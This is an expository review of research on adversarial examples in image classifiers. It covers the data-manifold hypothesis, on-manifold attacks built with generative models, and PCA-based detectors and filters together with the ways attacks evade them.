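The model also accounts for a 2019 experiment. Researchers altered CIFAR-10 images so that one network mistook birds for cats and cats for deer, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network still classified many unaltered cats correctly. In the model, the altered birds sit above the sheet with the label "cat", and the altered cats sit below it with the label "deer". A boundary that separates the two groups must pass between the sheet and each altered image.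 That leaves real cats on the "cat" side and real birds on the other, just as in the original network.

### Squiggles, where the manifold is known

Kindermans and Staats tested the hypothesis on Squiggles, their set of artificial drawings. Each drawing shows a curve, and they trained a network to detect whether the curve crosses itself. Their program generates 1,200 random numbers, the latent variables, which set the amplitudes, frequencies and phases of 300 sine waves. From these it computes 100 points along a curve, checks whether the curve crosses itself, and shades each pixel of a 60 × 60 image by its distance from the nearest point. The image depends only on the two coordinates of each point, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions, while the pixel space has 3,600.

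The network trained on 66 million drawings without repeats and classified 98.75% of new ones correctly. Kindermans and Staats then attacked it with PGD in two ways. In pixel space, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.15, about 0.0025 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, cut accuracy to 12.86%. In latent space, they perturbed the 1,200 numbers, so every result was a genuine squiggle. They then recomputed its true label. The most damaging latent attack, with a norm of 0.075, left accuracy at 94.8%.

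The two budgets are not comparable because one measures changes in brightness and the other measures changes in the recipe for the curve. But the latent attack did not fail because its budget was too small. Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes up to 4.8, and the attack became less effective beyond 0.075. Large changes to the recipe produced a different curve, which often had a different true label and was sometimes easier to classify. The attack pushed towards the wrong label without checking whether the true label had also changed, so a search that held the true label fixed might find somewhat more errors.

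The attacks also produced different kinds of error. Kindermans and Staats measured how hard each drawing is by estimating the smallest latent change that would alter its true label. By this estimate, about 6% of all drawings were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of those the network misclassified without any attack. Errors from the latent attack also tended to be close to the boundary, and many look ambiguous to people. The pixel attack worked on almost any drawing, including those with an obvious loop.

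If these errors arise because the attack leaves the manifold, thickening the manifold should prevent them. Kindermans and Staats retrained the network on drawings with added random noise, typically of L2 norm 4.8, so that a perturbation of 0.15 no longer produced an unfamiliar input. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis in Squiggles, because the experiment changes the supposed cause and measures the effect, but it is not conclusive, because training on noise also makes a network respond more smoothly in general.

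Noise training worked less well on images with more pixels. At 120 × 120 pixels, a perturbation needs a norm of 0.30 to change each pixel by as much as before, and perturbations of that size reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. The latent attack became even weaker, leaving accuracy at 98.62%. Similar noise training by other researchers had helped far less on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Kindermans and Staats point out that even ImageNet has only a small fraction as many training images as they used, and that many of its photographs could reasonably be given more than one label.

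### Concentric spheres, where the errors are on the manifold

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) also used synthetic data but found adversarial errors on the manifold itself. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on another 20 million.

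They then ran PGD but rescaled the point after every step to its original distance from the centre, so it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

High-dimensional geometry explains how errors can be rare yet close to most points. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. These errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the sphere's area is a small patch around the pole, far from most points. In $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so when $n$ is large, nearly all points lie close to the equator.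 A cap that contains 1% of them must therefore start close to the equator too.

For $n = 500$, the standard deviation is about 0.045 and the cap starts 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.10. A typical point therefore has to move only about 0.10 to reach an error. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance $d(E)$ to an error set $E$ that covers a fraction $\mu(E)$ of the inner sphere is at most of the order of

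$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The bound applies to any classifier, and it barely loosens as errors become rarer. Even if only one point in ten million is wrong, it comes to about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three different designs, and their errors were almost as far away as the bound allows.

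A simpler network shows where such rare errors come from. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network classifies every point correctly if every $\alpha_i$ is between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of $10^{-20}$. The errors in the coefficients average out on a random point, but an attacker can move the point along the axes with the worst coefficients. When they trained the same network on 50 million points, every coefficient was in range and no adversarial examples remained.

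Gilmer and colleagues conclude that, on this dataset, adversarial examples are ordinary errors that happen to be near correctly classified points, and that nothing about them shows they were tampered with.

This probably does not carry over to photographs. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, which leaves only one direction off the manifold, whereas a photograph supposedly has thousands. Kindermans and Staats also object that the spheres' points are not pictures or sounds, so the idea of an imperceptible change does not apply to them.

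Gilmer and colleagues found that their bound does not explain MNIST. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a set of errors can be far from most digits if it lies at the far end of a high-variance component. They constructed such a set, which contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. They also constructed a set at the end of a low-variance component, which contained only 0.01% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 0.084. When data vary this unevenly, vulnerability depends heavily on the direction in which the errors lie, and training has evidently put the network's errors closer to the digits than geometry requires.

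### How far attacks on images leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues directly measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, moving, turning, scaling and slanting each letter at random, so they could search the true manifold for the point nearest to an attacked image. They attacked the letters with PGD under an L∞ limit of 0.3. The nearest point was almost always the original letter, so the distance to the manifold was almost the full length of the perturbation, and the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

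They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat sheet through its 50 nearest neighbours. Many background pixels in such images are always black, so an image in which an attack has brightened them has zero probability under the data distribution. This is a stronger claim than PixelDefend's, which is that adversarial examples have low probability.

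As with the principal components, chance alone would produce much the same result. In 784 dimensions, the component of a random perturbation perpendicular to a 50-dimensional manifold has about 97% of the perturbation's length. Testing whether networks are especially vulnerable in off-manifold directions therefore requires comparing attacks with random perturbations.

Shamir and colleagues made that comparison using the same ratio of full length to projected length as Geyer and colleagues, but they measured perturbations instead of gradients and projected them onto a flat approximation of the manifold around each image. For a $k$-dimensional manifold in $n$-dimensional space, the ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$ for a random perturbation and 1 for one that lies in the manifold. For real images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder. They also ran PGD with every step confined to the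 approximate manifold and compared the distance it needed with the distance unrestricted PGD needed.

| Data | Ratio for a random perturbation | Ratio for the attack | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, flat manifold | 4.9 | 1.0 | – |
| Synthetic, trigonometric | 4.9 | 32.8 | – |
| Synthetic, polynomial | 4.9 | 18.1 | – |
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 times |
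| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

On the two curved synthetic manifolds, the attack was much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction would be, as the dimpled model predicts. On the flat manifold, the attack stayed almost entirely within the manifold. Shamir and colleagues expected this because a flat boundary already separates the classes there, so dimples would not help. The linear-subspace theorem guarantees that the gradient has a sizeable component perpendicular to a flat manifold, so the two results are compatible only if the component along the manifold was much larger.

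The results on real images are less striking. Only CIFAR-10 exceeds the random ratio, and only slightly, while MNIST falls well below it. The last column fits the same reading, because if a network's gradient were equally strong in both kinds of direction, confining the attack to the manifold would also lengthen it by about $\sqrt{n/k}$. Shamir and colleagues add that the on-manifold part of the perturbation contributed only 8%, 4% and 2% of the attack's effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Those figures are close to its share of the squared length, about 7%, 3% and 3%, as expected in a locally linear network, where each part of a gradient step contributes in proportion to its squared length.

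These measurements show that typical attacks on images leave the manifold, but they don't show that the networks cause this. Most directions lead off the manifold, and the networks are sensitive to changes in those directions too. A detector can work whatever the cause, because it relies only on the attacked image being off the manifold.

### Attacks that follow a learned manifold

An attacker who wants to stay on the manifold of photographs has to approximate it with a generative model. Stutz and colleagues used a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish its outputs from real images. They encoded a test image as a short latent code, changed the code slightly to raise the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. This altered meaningful features of the image, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, rather than adding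 static.

Meaningful changes can alter what the image shows. Stutz and colleagues therefore count a result as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the original label remains the most probable one under the true data distribution:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x}) > p(y'\mid\tilde{x}) \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

They could not compute these probabilities for real images, so they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class and assumed that the one for fives, for example, would generate only fives.

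Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, mistakes on inputs that the data distribution could have produced. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was clearest for the computer-generated letters and EMNIST. It was weaker for pictures of clothing, where they say the VAE-GAN's outputs were not close enough to real errors. These results are good evidence that the two kinds of attack exploit different weaknesses, because more data should have made ordinary attacks harder too if they exploited the same errors.

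Xiao and colleagues reached a less comfortable conclusion for the off-manifold hypothesis. They ran PGD in the latent space of generative models that take the desired class as an input, and compared it with ordinary PGD. The table gives the accuracy that each attack left on CIFAR-10:

| Network's training | No attack | Ordinary PGD | PGD in latent space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
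| Ordinary adversarial images | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| Generated adversarial images | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |

Training against either attack gave little or no protection against the other, which fits the finding that they exploit different weaknesses. The latent attack severely reduced accuracy, though it should have done almost no harm if errors were mostly off the manifold. By contrast, a latent attack on Squiggles had reduced accuracy by only four percentage points.

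Part of the difference probably comes from the training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while Squiggles had 66 million, and according to Stutz and colleagues, a less accurate network has more errors on the manifold. The measurement may also contribute. Xiao and colleagues had no ground truth for recomputing labels, and they acknowledge that their generated images could be far from the originals. If the generator produces an ambiguous animal or a smudge, the result counts as a success even though it is neither on the manifold nor a clear example of its class.

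Xiao and colleagues also tested attacks with a fixed L2 budget, restricted to either the first 500 principal components of the image's class or the last 500. Accuracy on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell to 12% when the attack used the first 500 and to 22% when it used the last 500. They call the first kind of attack on-manifold, but 500 components span a flat subspace far bigger than the manifold. A point can lie in that subspace and still be off the manifold, just as the centre of a circle lies in the circle's plane but not on the circle. The experiment does show that an attacker can fool the network without changing the low-variance components.

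Newer attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) partly turn a photograph into noise, then denoise it. After each step, they query the classifier and nudge the unfinished image towards a wrong label. With 720 queries per image, the attack cut the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%.

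Images altered by the diffusion attack look natural by the usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the means and covariances of the features that an image-recognition network computes for two batches of images, and lower values mean more similar batches. Unaltered photographs scored 57.8 and the attacked ones 59.6, whereas images from a conventional pixel attack scored 94.0. The diffusion attack is therefore much harder to detect with such batch statistics, but matching means and covariances does not guarantee that each image lies on the manifold.

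FID also cannot show whether an image's true label has changed. Chen and colleagues made their attack stronger by steering the diffusion model towards the label that the classifier ranked second. Average accuracy fell to 6.1%, but FID rose to 67.4, and they warn that such steering can introduce features of the competing class. NatADiff, an earlier attack that they use for comparison, prompts its diffusion model with both the true class and the target class, so a classifier that reports the target class may be partly right. Shamir and colleagues' experiments had the same problem. Their on-manifold attack made the network classify a 7 as a 9 by drawing a loop at the top, and they note that the result looks like a 9 to people as well.

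Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, use the manifold to make attacks transfer from one network to another. They argue that ordinary attacks drift off the manifold, where different networks' boundaries differ, so a perturbation that fools one network often fails on the next. They therefore pass the image through an "anchoring" operation before each gradient computation. This improved ten existing attacks against a range of networks without exceeding the usual perturbation limit. However, the operation is often just resizing the image or reducing its number of brightness levels, and they concede that this only approximates anchoring. Both operations also remove fine detail, which could help an attack transfer even if staying near the manifold made no difference.

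### How much of pixel space does one class fill?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask about the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. If the set for "cat" extends through almost all of pixel space, every photograph of a dog will have a "cat" input nearby, whether or not that input lies on the data manifold.

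To sample the set, they start from random noise, in which every pixel value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They adjust the image to raise the probability of "cat" and stop as soon as it passes 90%. They then compute the covariance matrix of many such samples, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, and summarise it by the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

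The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $D$ if it is spread equally over all $D$ directions. The images from the two-pixel camera in the description of PCA had variances of 9 and 1, which give a ratio of $10^2/82 \approx 1.2$, so they are close to one-dimensional.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network's samples, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A different estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network's samples and about 20 for natural images. The gap was even larger on ImageNet, where the network's samples had over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions and natural images had about 20.

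Salvatore and colleagues use an ellipsoid to show why a set with many dimensions should be close to everything. Let the ellipsoid have $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, and choose its centre and a separate point uniformly at random, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. The difference between the two has a variance of $\tfrac{1}{12} + \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{6}$ along every direction. No point of the ellipsoid can reduce the distance in the $D-d$ directions it lacks. In the other $d$ directions, the ellipsoid covers the distance out to its effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$, the root mean square of its semi-axes. The expected squared distance is therefore about

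$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2.$$

In their simulation with $D = 3{,}072$, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for ellipsoids with all 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still four times the longest perturbation that an L∞ limit of 8/255 allows. The ellipsoid model explains why more dimensions bring a set closer, but not why adversarial perturbations are as small as they are.

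If the argument is right, more robust networks should have class regions with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under strong attacks. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the distance from noise to the class region grew. Samples from ordinary networks look like static. The paper shows samples from four networks, and the most robust of these, which classifies 71% of images correctly under attack, produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer. Those three classes had the network's lowest participation ratios, between 80 and 140.

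These numbers are hard to interpret because the searches started from noise. Uniform noise already has a participation ratio close to 3,072, because its pixel values vary equally and independently. For the least robust networks, the search stopped after barely moving, so the samples were still essentially noise and had about the same dimensionality. If the searches had started from photographs and moved as little, the participation ratio should have stayed near that of photographs.

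This also weakens the test across networks. If a network resists small changes, the search has to move further, which erases more of the noise. Robustness, distance and participation ratio could therefore change together even if dimensionality had no causal effect. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from natural images and found slightly shorter distances that correlated strongly with those from noise. That supports their claim about distance, but it doesn't show that the number of dimensions is independent of the starting point.

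Comparing 3,060 with 10 is also flawed because it compares everything a network accepts as a cat with the cat pictures that cameras produce, which are a much smaller set than everything a person would accept. A network's confidence changes continuously, so an input with 95% confidence stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. The set of inputs above 90% therefore always has all 3,072 dimensions, for robust and fragile networks alike, and the participation ratio measures only how evenly the samples spread. The set of images that people accept as cats also has all 3,072 dimensions, since people still see a cat when a photograph has faint static.

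Despite these objections, a tiny adjustment to almost any patch of noise will still make a standard network classify it as any class with high confidence. This fits the off-manifold hypothesis well, since noise is about as far from natural images as an input can be.

### What a projection should show

Each view implies a different result when an attacked image is projected. The table assumes that the projection was fitted only to clean images and that the attacker ignores the detector.

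| View | Position in a plot of two leading components | Distance from the manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold attacks, including the dimpled model | Almost unchanged | Grows by nearly the length of the perturbation |
| Errors on a high-dimensional manifold, as on the spheres | Inside the cloud | Zero |
| Generalisation errors found with a generative model | Moves as the content changes, but stays among natural images | Near zero if the generative model is good |
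| Class regions that fill most of pixel space | Almost unchanged | Usually grows, because most directions lead off the manifold |

We can't decide between these views from a two-dimensional plot, because the attacked image stays among the natural ones in every row. Distance from the manifold is more informative, but it works only if the perturbation can be distinguished from the noise and compression artefacts that also put natural photographs slightly off the manifold.

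Even on the spheres, a batch of attacked points could look unusual in the right projection. If the errors cover a cap containing 1% of the inner sphere and the attacker always stops just inside it, every attacked point lies about 2.33 standard deviations from the equator along the cap's axis. Only 1% of natural points lie that far out, so the coordinate along this axis would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 99%, even though every attacked point is on the manifold. PCA ranks every direction equally here, so the axis would have to come from the classifier, as in the second version of the toy example.

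## Do the low-variance principal components give adversarial images away?

Even a random perturbation can be large along the low-variance components compared with the natural variation there. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used this mismatch to build a detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*.

### The whitening detector

The detector works in four steps:

1. Fit PCA to clean training images, which gives the components $p_j$ and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each of them.
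2. For a test image $x$, compute the coefficient along every component and divide it by the natural standard deviation: $c_j = p_j^T(x-\bar{x})/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$.
3. Keep only the coefficients of the low-variance components at the end of the list.
4. Compute the variance of those coefficients. The higher it is, the more suspicious the image.

Step 2, whitening, rescales the components so that natural data have a variance of 1 along each. A given change in the pixels then produces a larger change in the whitened coefficients along components where natural images vary less. The two-pixel camera's components have variances of 9 and 1, so moving an image by one unit along the first component changes its whitened coefficient by a third, while moving it one unit along the second changes that coefficient by 1.

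The contrast is far greater on CIFAR-10. By the earlier estimates, natural images have a standard deviation of about 7 along the first component and about 0.006 along each of the last 1,024. Randomly adding or subtracting 10/255 at every pixel value typically moves the image by 0.039 along any one direction. After whitening, that movement is less than 0.006 along the first component but about 6.5 along each of the last 1,024. Such a change would raise a typical natural image's score from about 1 to more than 40.

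Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 photographs. They used FGSM with a step of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and an iterative attack with steps of 1 and a penalty on the L2 norm of the perturbation. Each attack targeted a random wrong label, and they kept only the images for which the network gave that label a probability above 50%.

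| Data | Values per image | Components used | AUC, FGSM | AUC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 700th to last | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2,500th to last | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 10,000th to last | 100% | 92.4% |

Every FGSM image scored more than ten standard deviations from the average clean score. On MNIST, the gap was more than ten billion standard deviations. A gap that large suggests something odd about the data, which Carlini and Wagner later identified.

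Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by adding a term to the iterative attack that kept the score within one standard deviation of the clean average. The attack then found no adversarial MNIST digits and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. But this was harder than evading a detector would normally be, because about a third of clean images would also fall outside that range if clean scores follow a bell curve.

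Papers use different words for the principal components with the least variance. Hendrycks and Gimpel call them "lower-ranked", because they come low in a ranking by variance. Carlini and Wagner call them "larger", and Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, call them "large", apparently because they have higher position numbers in that ranking. "Low-variance" is unambiguous, whereas a reader who took "larger" to mean larger variance would get the finding backwards.

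### Black borders on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner repeated the MNIST experiment with their own attack. They measured how heavily a set of images uses component $j$ by averaging the size of its coefficient over all $N$ images:

$$S(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|p_j^T(x_i-\bar{x})\right|.$$

Natural and adversarial digits had the same averages on the leading components but clearly different averages on the low-variance components, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported.

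The difference came from the edges of the images. Each MNIST digit sits in the middle of a larger black frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. PCA ranks directions without variance last, and on MNIST the last 74 components consist mostly of border pixels. Together they hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance, about what rounding errors leave when the true variance is zero. An ordinary attack brightens some of the border pixels slightly, and whitening divides that change by a standard deviation close to zero, which makes it very large.

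This also explains the ten billion standard deviations. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST score uses the 85 components from 700 to 784, including the 74 that Carlini and Wagner identified. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the total variance of MNIST is about 50, so the natural spread along any of those 74 components is less than $10^{-14}$. A change of 0.04 is trillions of times that spread.

The border pixels play the same role as $w$ in the first version of the toy example, where that coordinate is zero in all natural data. They expose an attacker who is unaware of the detector, but checking whether the border is black would provide the same evidence without PCA. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker might avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. They conclude that the signal is an artefact of MNIST and not an intrinsic property of adversarial examples.

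### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, so they have no such border. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images, although Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported AUCs of 92.8% and 100% on the same dataset.

Differences in attack size probably explain much of the disagreement. An FGSM step of 10/255 has an L2 norm of up to 2.17. In another of Carlini and Wagner's experiments, their attack perturbed CIFAR-10 images by an average norm of 0.169. If a perturbation of that length is spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, it moves the image by 0.003 along each, or half the natural spread on the last 1,024 components. The whitened score of a typical image would then rise from 1 to about 1.25, compared with more than 40 for FGSM.

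Scores probably vary a good deal between photographs, because a photograph of gravel has much more fine detail than one of a clear sky. This variation would make a rise of a quarter harder to spot. It would also explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack, which took smaller steps than FGSM, was harder to detect on photographs.

The measurements also differed. Carlini and Wagner averaged each component's coefficients over many images, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel combined hundreds of whitened coefficients from a single image. A weak signal might therefore show up in Hendrycks and Gimpel's measurement but not in Carlini and Wagner's. The two studies suggest that low-variance components reveal large, carelessly made perturbations of photographs but are little help in detecting the smallest perturbations that fool the classifier.

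### Filtering out the low-variance components

If attacks depend on the low-variance components, a defender could delete those components instead of inspecting them. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) proposed this defence in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*. The classifier receives only an image's coordinates on the leading $K$ components, both in training and in use.

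Carlini and Wagner tested the idea on MNIST by training 26 fully connected networks with values of $K$ from 9 to 784. Each had two hidden layers of 100 units. Networks with more than 25 components classified at least 97% of digits correctly, and those with fewer than 25 were less accurate. The network with 25 was the hardest to fool. An attacker who knew all about it needed perturbations nearly three times as long, on average, as to fool the network with all 784 components.

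That is a real gain, but fully connected networks are a weak starting point. Image classifiers are usually convolutional and apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Carlini and Wagner found that almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool than the 25-component network and more accurate, at 99.5%.

A list of PCA coordinates has no spatial layout, so a convolutional network can't use it directly. Carlini and Wagner instead reduced each image to its leading components, rebuilt the image from them, and trained a convolutional network on the rebuilt images. This let them separate the effect of the filtering from that of the network's design. The network reached 99% accuracy with 25 or more components but was no harder to fool than a convolutional network trained on the original images.

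This shows that adversarial examples also exist within the leading components. In the earlier notation, the perturbation's two parts are perpendicular, so

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \|\delta_{\text{in}}\|_2^2 + \|\delta_{\text{out}}\|_2^2.$$

A filtered classifier ignores $\delta_{\text{out}}$, so this part lengthens the perturbation without helping to change the label. The shortest successful perturbation therefore has $\delta_{\text{out}} = 0$, apart from small corrections to keep pixel values in the allowed range. It lies within the leading $K$ components and leaves the whitened coefficients of the others unchanged. Carlini and Wagner report that images attacked in this way evade Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector.

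The evasion attempts by Hendrycks and Gimpel failed because they let the attack move in every direction and then penalised the result. Restricting the attack to the leading components from the start solves this problem. Xiao and colleagues' attack on the first 500 components of CIFAR-10 images showed that this is possible on more than digits.

### Robust directions are not simply high-variance ones

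Steunou and colleagues tested whether the choice of leading components matters. They compared ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, which builds each component from a small share of the pixels, here about 5%. Both versions kept between 100 and 200 components and passed the coordinates to a small fully connected network. On MNIST, an FGSM attack with an L∞ limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy to below 80% with ordinary PCA, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At a limit of 0.2, accuracy was still about 70% with sparse PCA but close to chance with ordinary PCA.

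They explain the difference with a bound for linear classifiers. If the classifier gives the coordinates weights $a$, its weights on the original pixels are $P_ma$, and an L∞ attack of size $\epsilon$ can change the score by at most

$$\epsilon\,\|P_ma\|_1 = \epsilon\sum_i|(P_ma)_i|.$$

For example, suppose a component of length 1 gives equal weight to all 784 pixels. Each weight is 1/28 and the weights add up to 28, so an attack that changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 0.1$ can move the coordinate by up to 2.8. If the component uses only 39 pixels, each weight is $1/\sqrt{39}$ and the same attack can move the coordinate by up to about 0.62. An attacker with an L2 budget can move both coordinates equally far, because both components have length 1. This fits Steunou and colleagues' finding that PCA and sparse PCA performed similarly on MNIST under small L2 attacks, though sparse PCA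 did better as those attacks grew.

Sparse PCA also had the advantage in the second task, distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs in grey CIFAR-10 images. With either method, keeping more components raised accuracy on clean images and slightly lowered robustness. Sparse components hold less variance than ordinary ones by construction but were still safer here, so variance is a poor predictor of which directions an attacker can exploit.

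Research on adversarial training supports the same conclusion. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) compares the weights of ordinary and adversarially trained networks with the leading components of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. The ordinary networks' weights aligned more closely with the leading components. The paper concludes that reducing the data with PCA appears to conflict with the aims of adversarial training.

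This need not conflict with Geyer and colleagues' finding that adversarial training brought gradients closer to the PCA subspace. Their data had no variance outside that subspace, so adversarial training only had to suppress directions that carried no information. With unreduced data, some of the lower-variance components may be worth using.

In a related test, Salvatore and colleagues took the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class and compared its main directions with the components that hold 90% of the variance of natural images. The two aligned barely better than chance, and only slightly better for more robust networks. But their searches for these inputs started from noise, which is not concentrated in the leading components, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of weights.

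### Filtering larger photographs

Dataset-wide PCA takes a lot of memory and computation for large images, because the covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of pixel values. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the matrix for a dataset of such photographs would have more than 22 billion entries.

Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, avoided this by fitting PCA to each image separately. They treated each row of pixels as a data point and rebuilt the image from its 36 leading components. On 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition, this filter lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy on clean images from 95.6% to 79.6%. JPEG compression lowered it only to 88.3% and mostly resisted attacks at least as well as the PCA filter.

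They also derived an attack for an adversary who knows about the filter. It replaces the gradient of the loss with its projection onto the retained components, $P_mP_m^T\nabla_xJ$, so that none of the perturbation falls on components the filter will remove. JPEG was again the most successful defence they tried against this attack.

Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) tested more networks in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. They compressed ImageNet photographs with PCA and passed them to existing classifiers without retraining. Before any attack, compression reduced accuracy from 67.3% to 41.8% for the small network ResNet-18 and from 80.1% to 54.1% for the larger ResNet-50. Accuracy fell less, from 78.8% to 67.3%, for ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, which is a newer type of network. Retraining might recover some of the lost accuracy, since the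 MNIST networks trained on filtered digits remained accurate.

When Evans and colleagues ran PGD on the compressed photographs, accuracy fell to 1% or less on all three. They added the perturbation after compression, so the classifier received all of it, including the part outside the leading components that a PCA filter would have removed. The result therefore does not show that a PCA filter fails against PGD.

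They argue instead that compression moves images closer to the decision boundary, which makes classifiers easier to fool. For PCA, the effect looks small when the attacks are the same size. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, PGD with a limit of 0.02 reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 28.5% on ordinary images and 24.3% on compressed ones. Some networks show larger gaps on ImageNet, but the default settings that Evans and colleagues list give PGD a limit of 0.02 and ten steps on compressed images, and about 0.008 and five steps on ordinary ones.

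Other recent work applies PCA to a network's features instead of the pixels. The detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026), for example, applies it to the features of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

### Removing components until the label changes

*Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples* (Jere, Herbig and colleagues, 2020) uses single-image PCA to detect attacks rather than remove them. It treats a 224 × 224 colour photograph as 224 rows of 672 numbers, which gives 224 components. The leading components are patterns that many rows share. For instance, a picture of vertical stripes has identical rows, so very few components reproduce it.

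"Low-variance" therefore describes detail that contributes little to the variation among the rows of one picture, which differs from its meaning in the whitening detector. The method needs no training images to find the components, and the amount of computation does not depend on the size of the dataset.

The detector first classifies the full image. It then removes components one at a time, starting with the one of lowest variance, and classifies the rebuilt image after each removal. It stops when the original label is no longer the top prediction. The number of components at this point is $k$, and $p$ is the probability the network gives to the original label there. Each image becomes a point $(k, p)$, and a second classifier learns to separate clean points from adversarial ones.

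Jere and colleagues tried three ImageNet networks and three attacks:

- DeepFool, which looks for a short path to the decision boundary.
- The Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes pixels one at a time, choosing those with the most effect.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack.

The experiment used 100 adversarial images for each combination of network and attack, and 128 correctly classified clean images for comparison. The second classifier was right 94.81% of the time when tested on the same network and attack it was trained on. The average detection rate across all networks and attacks was 93.36%, so what it learned from one attack largely carried over to the others. However, all three attacks are designed to keep the change to the image small, unlike FGSM and PGD.

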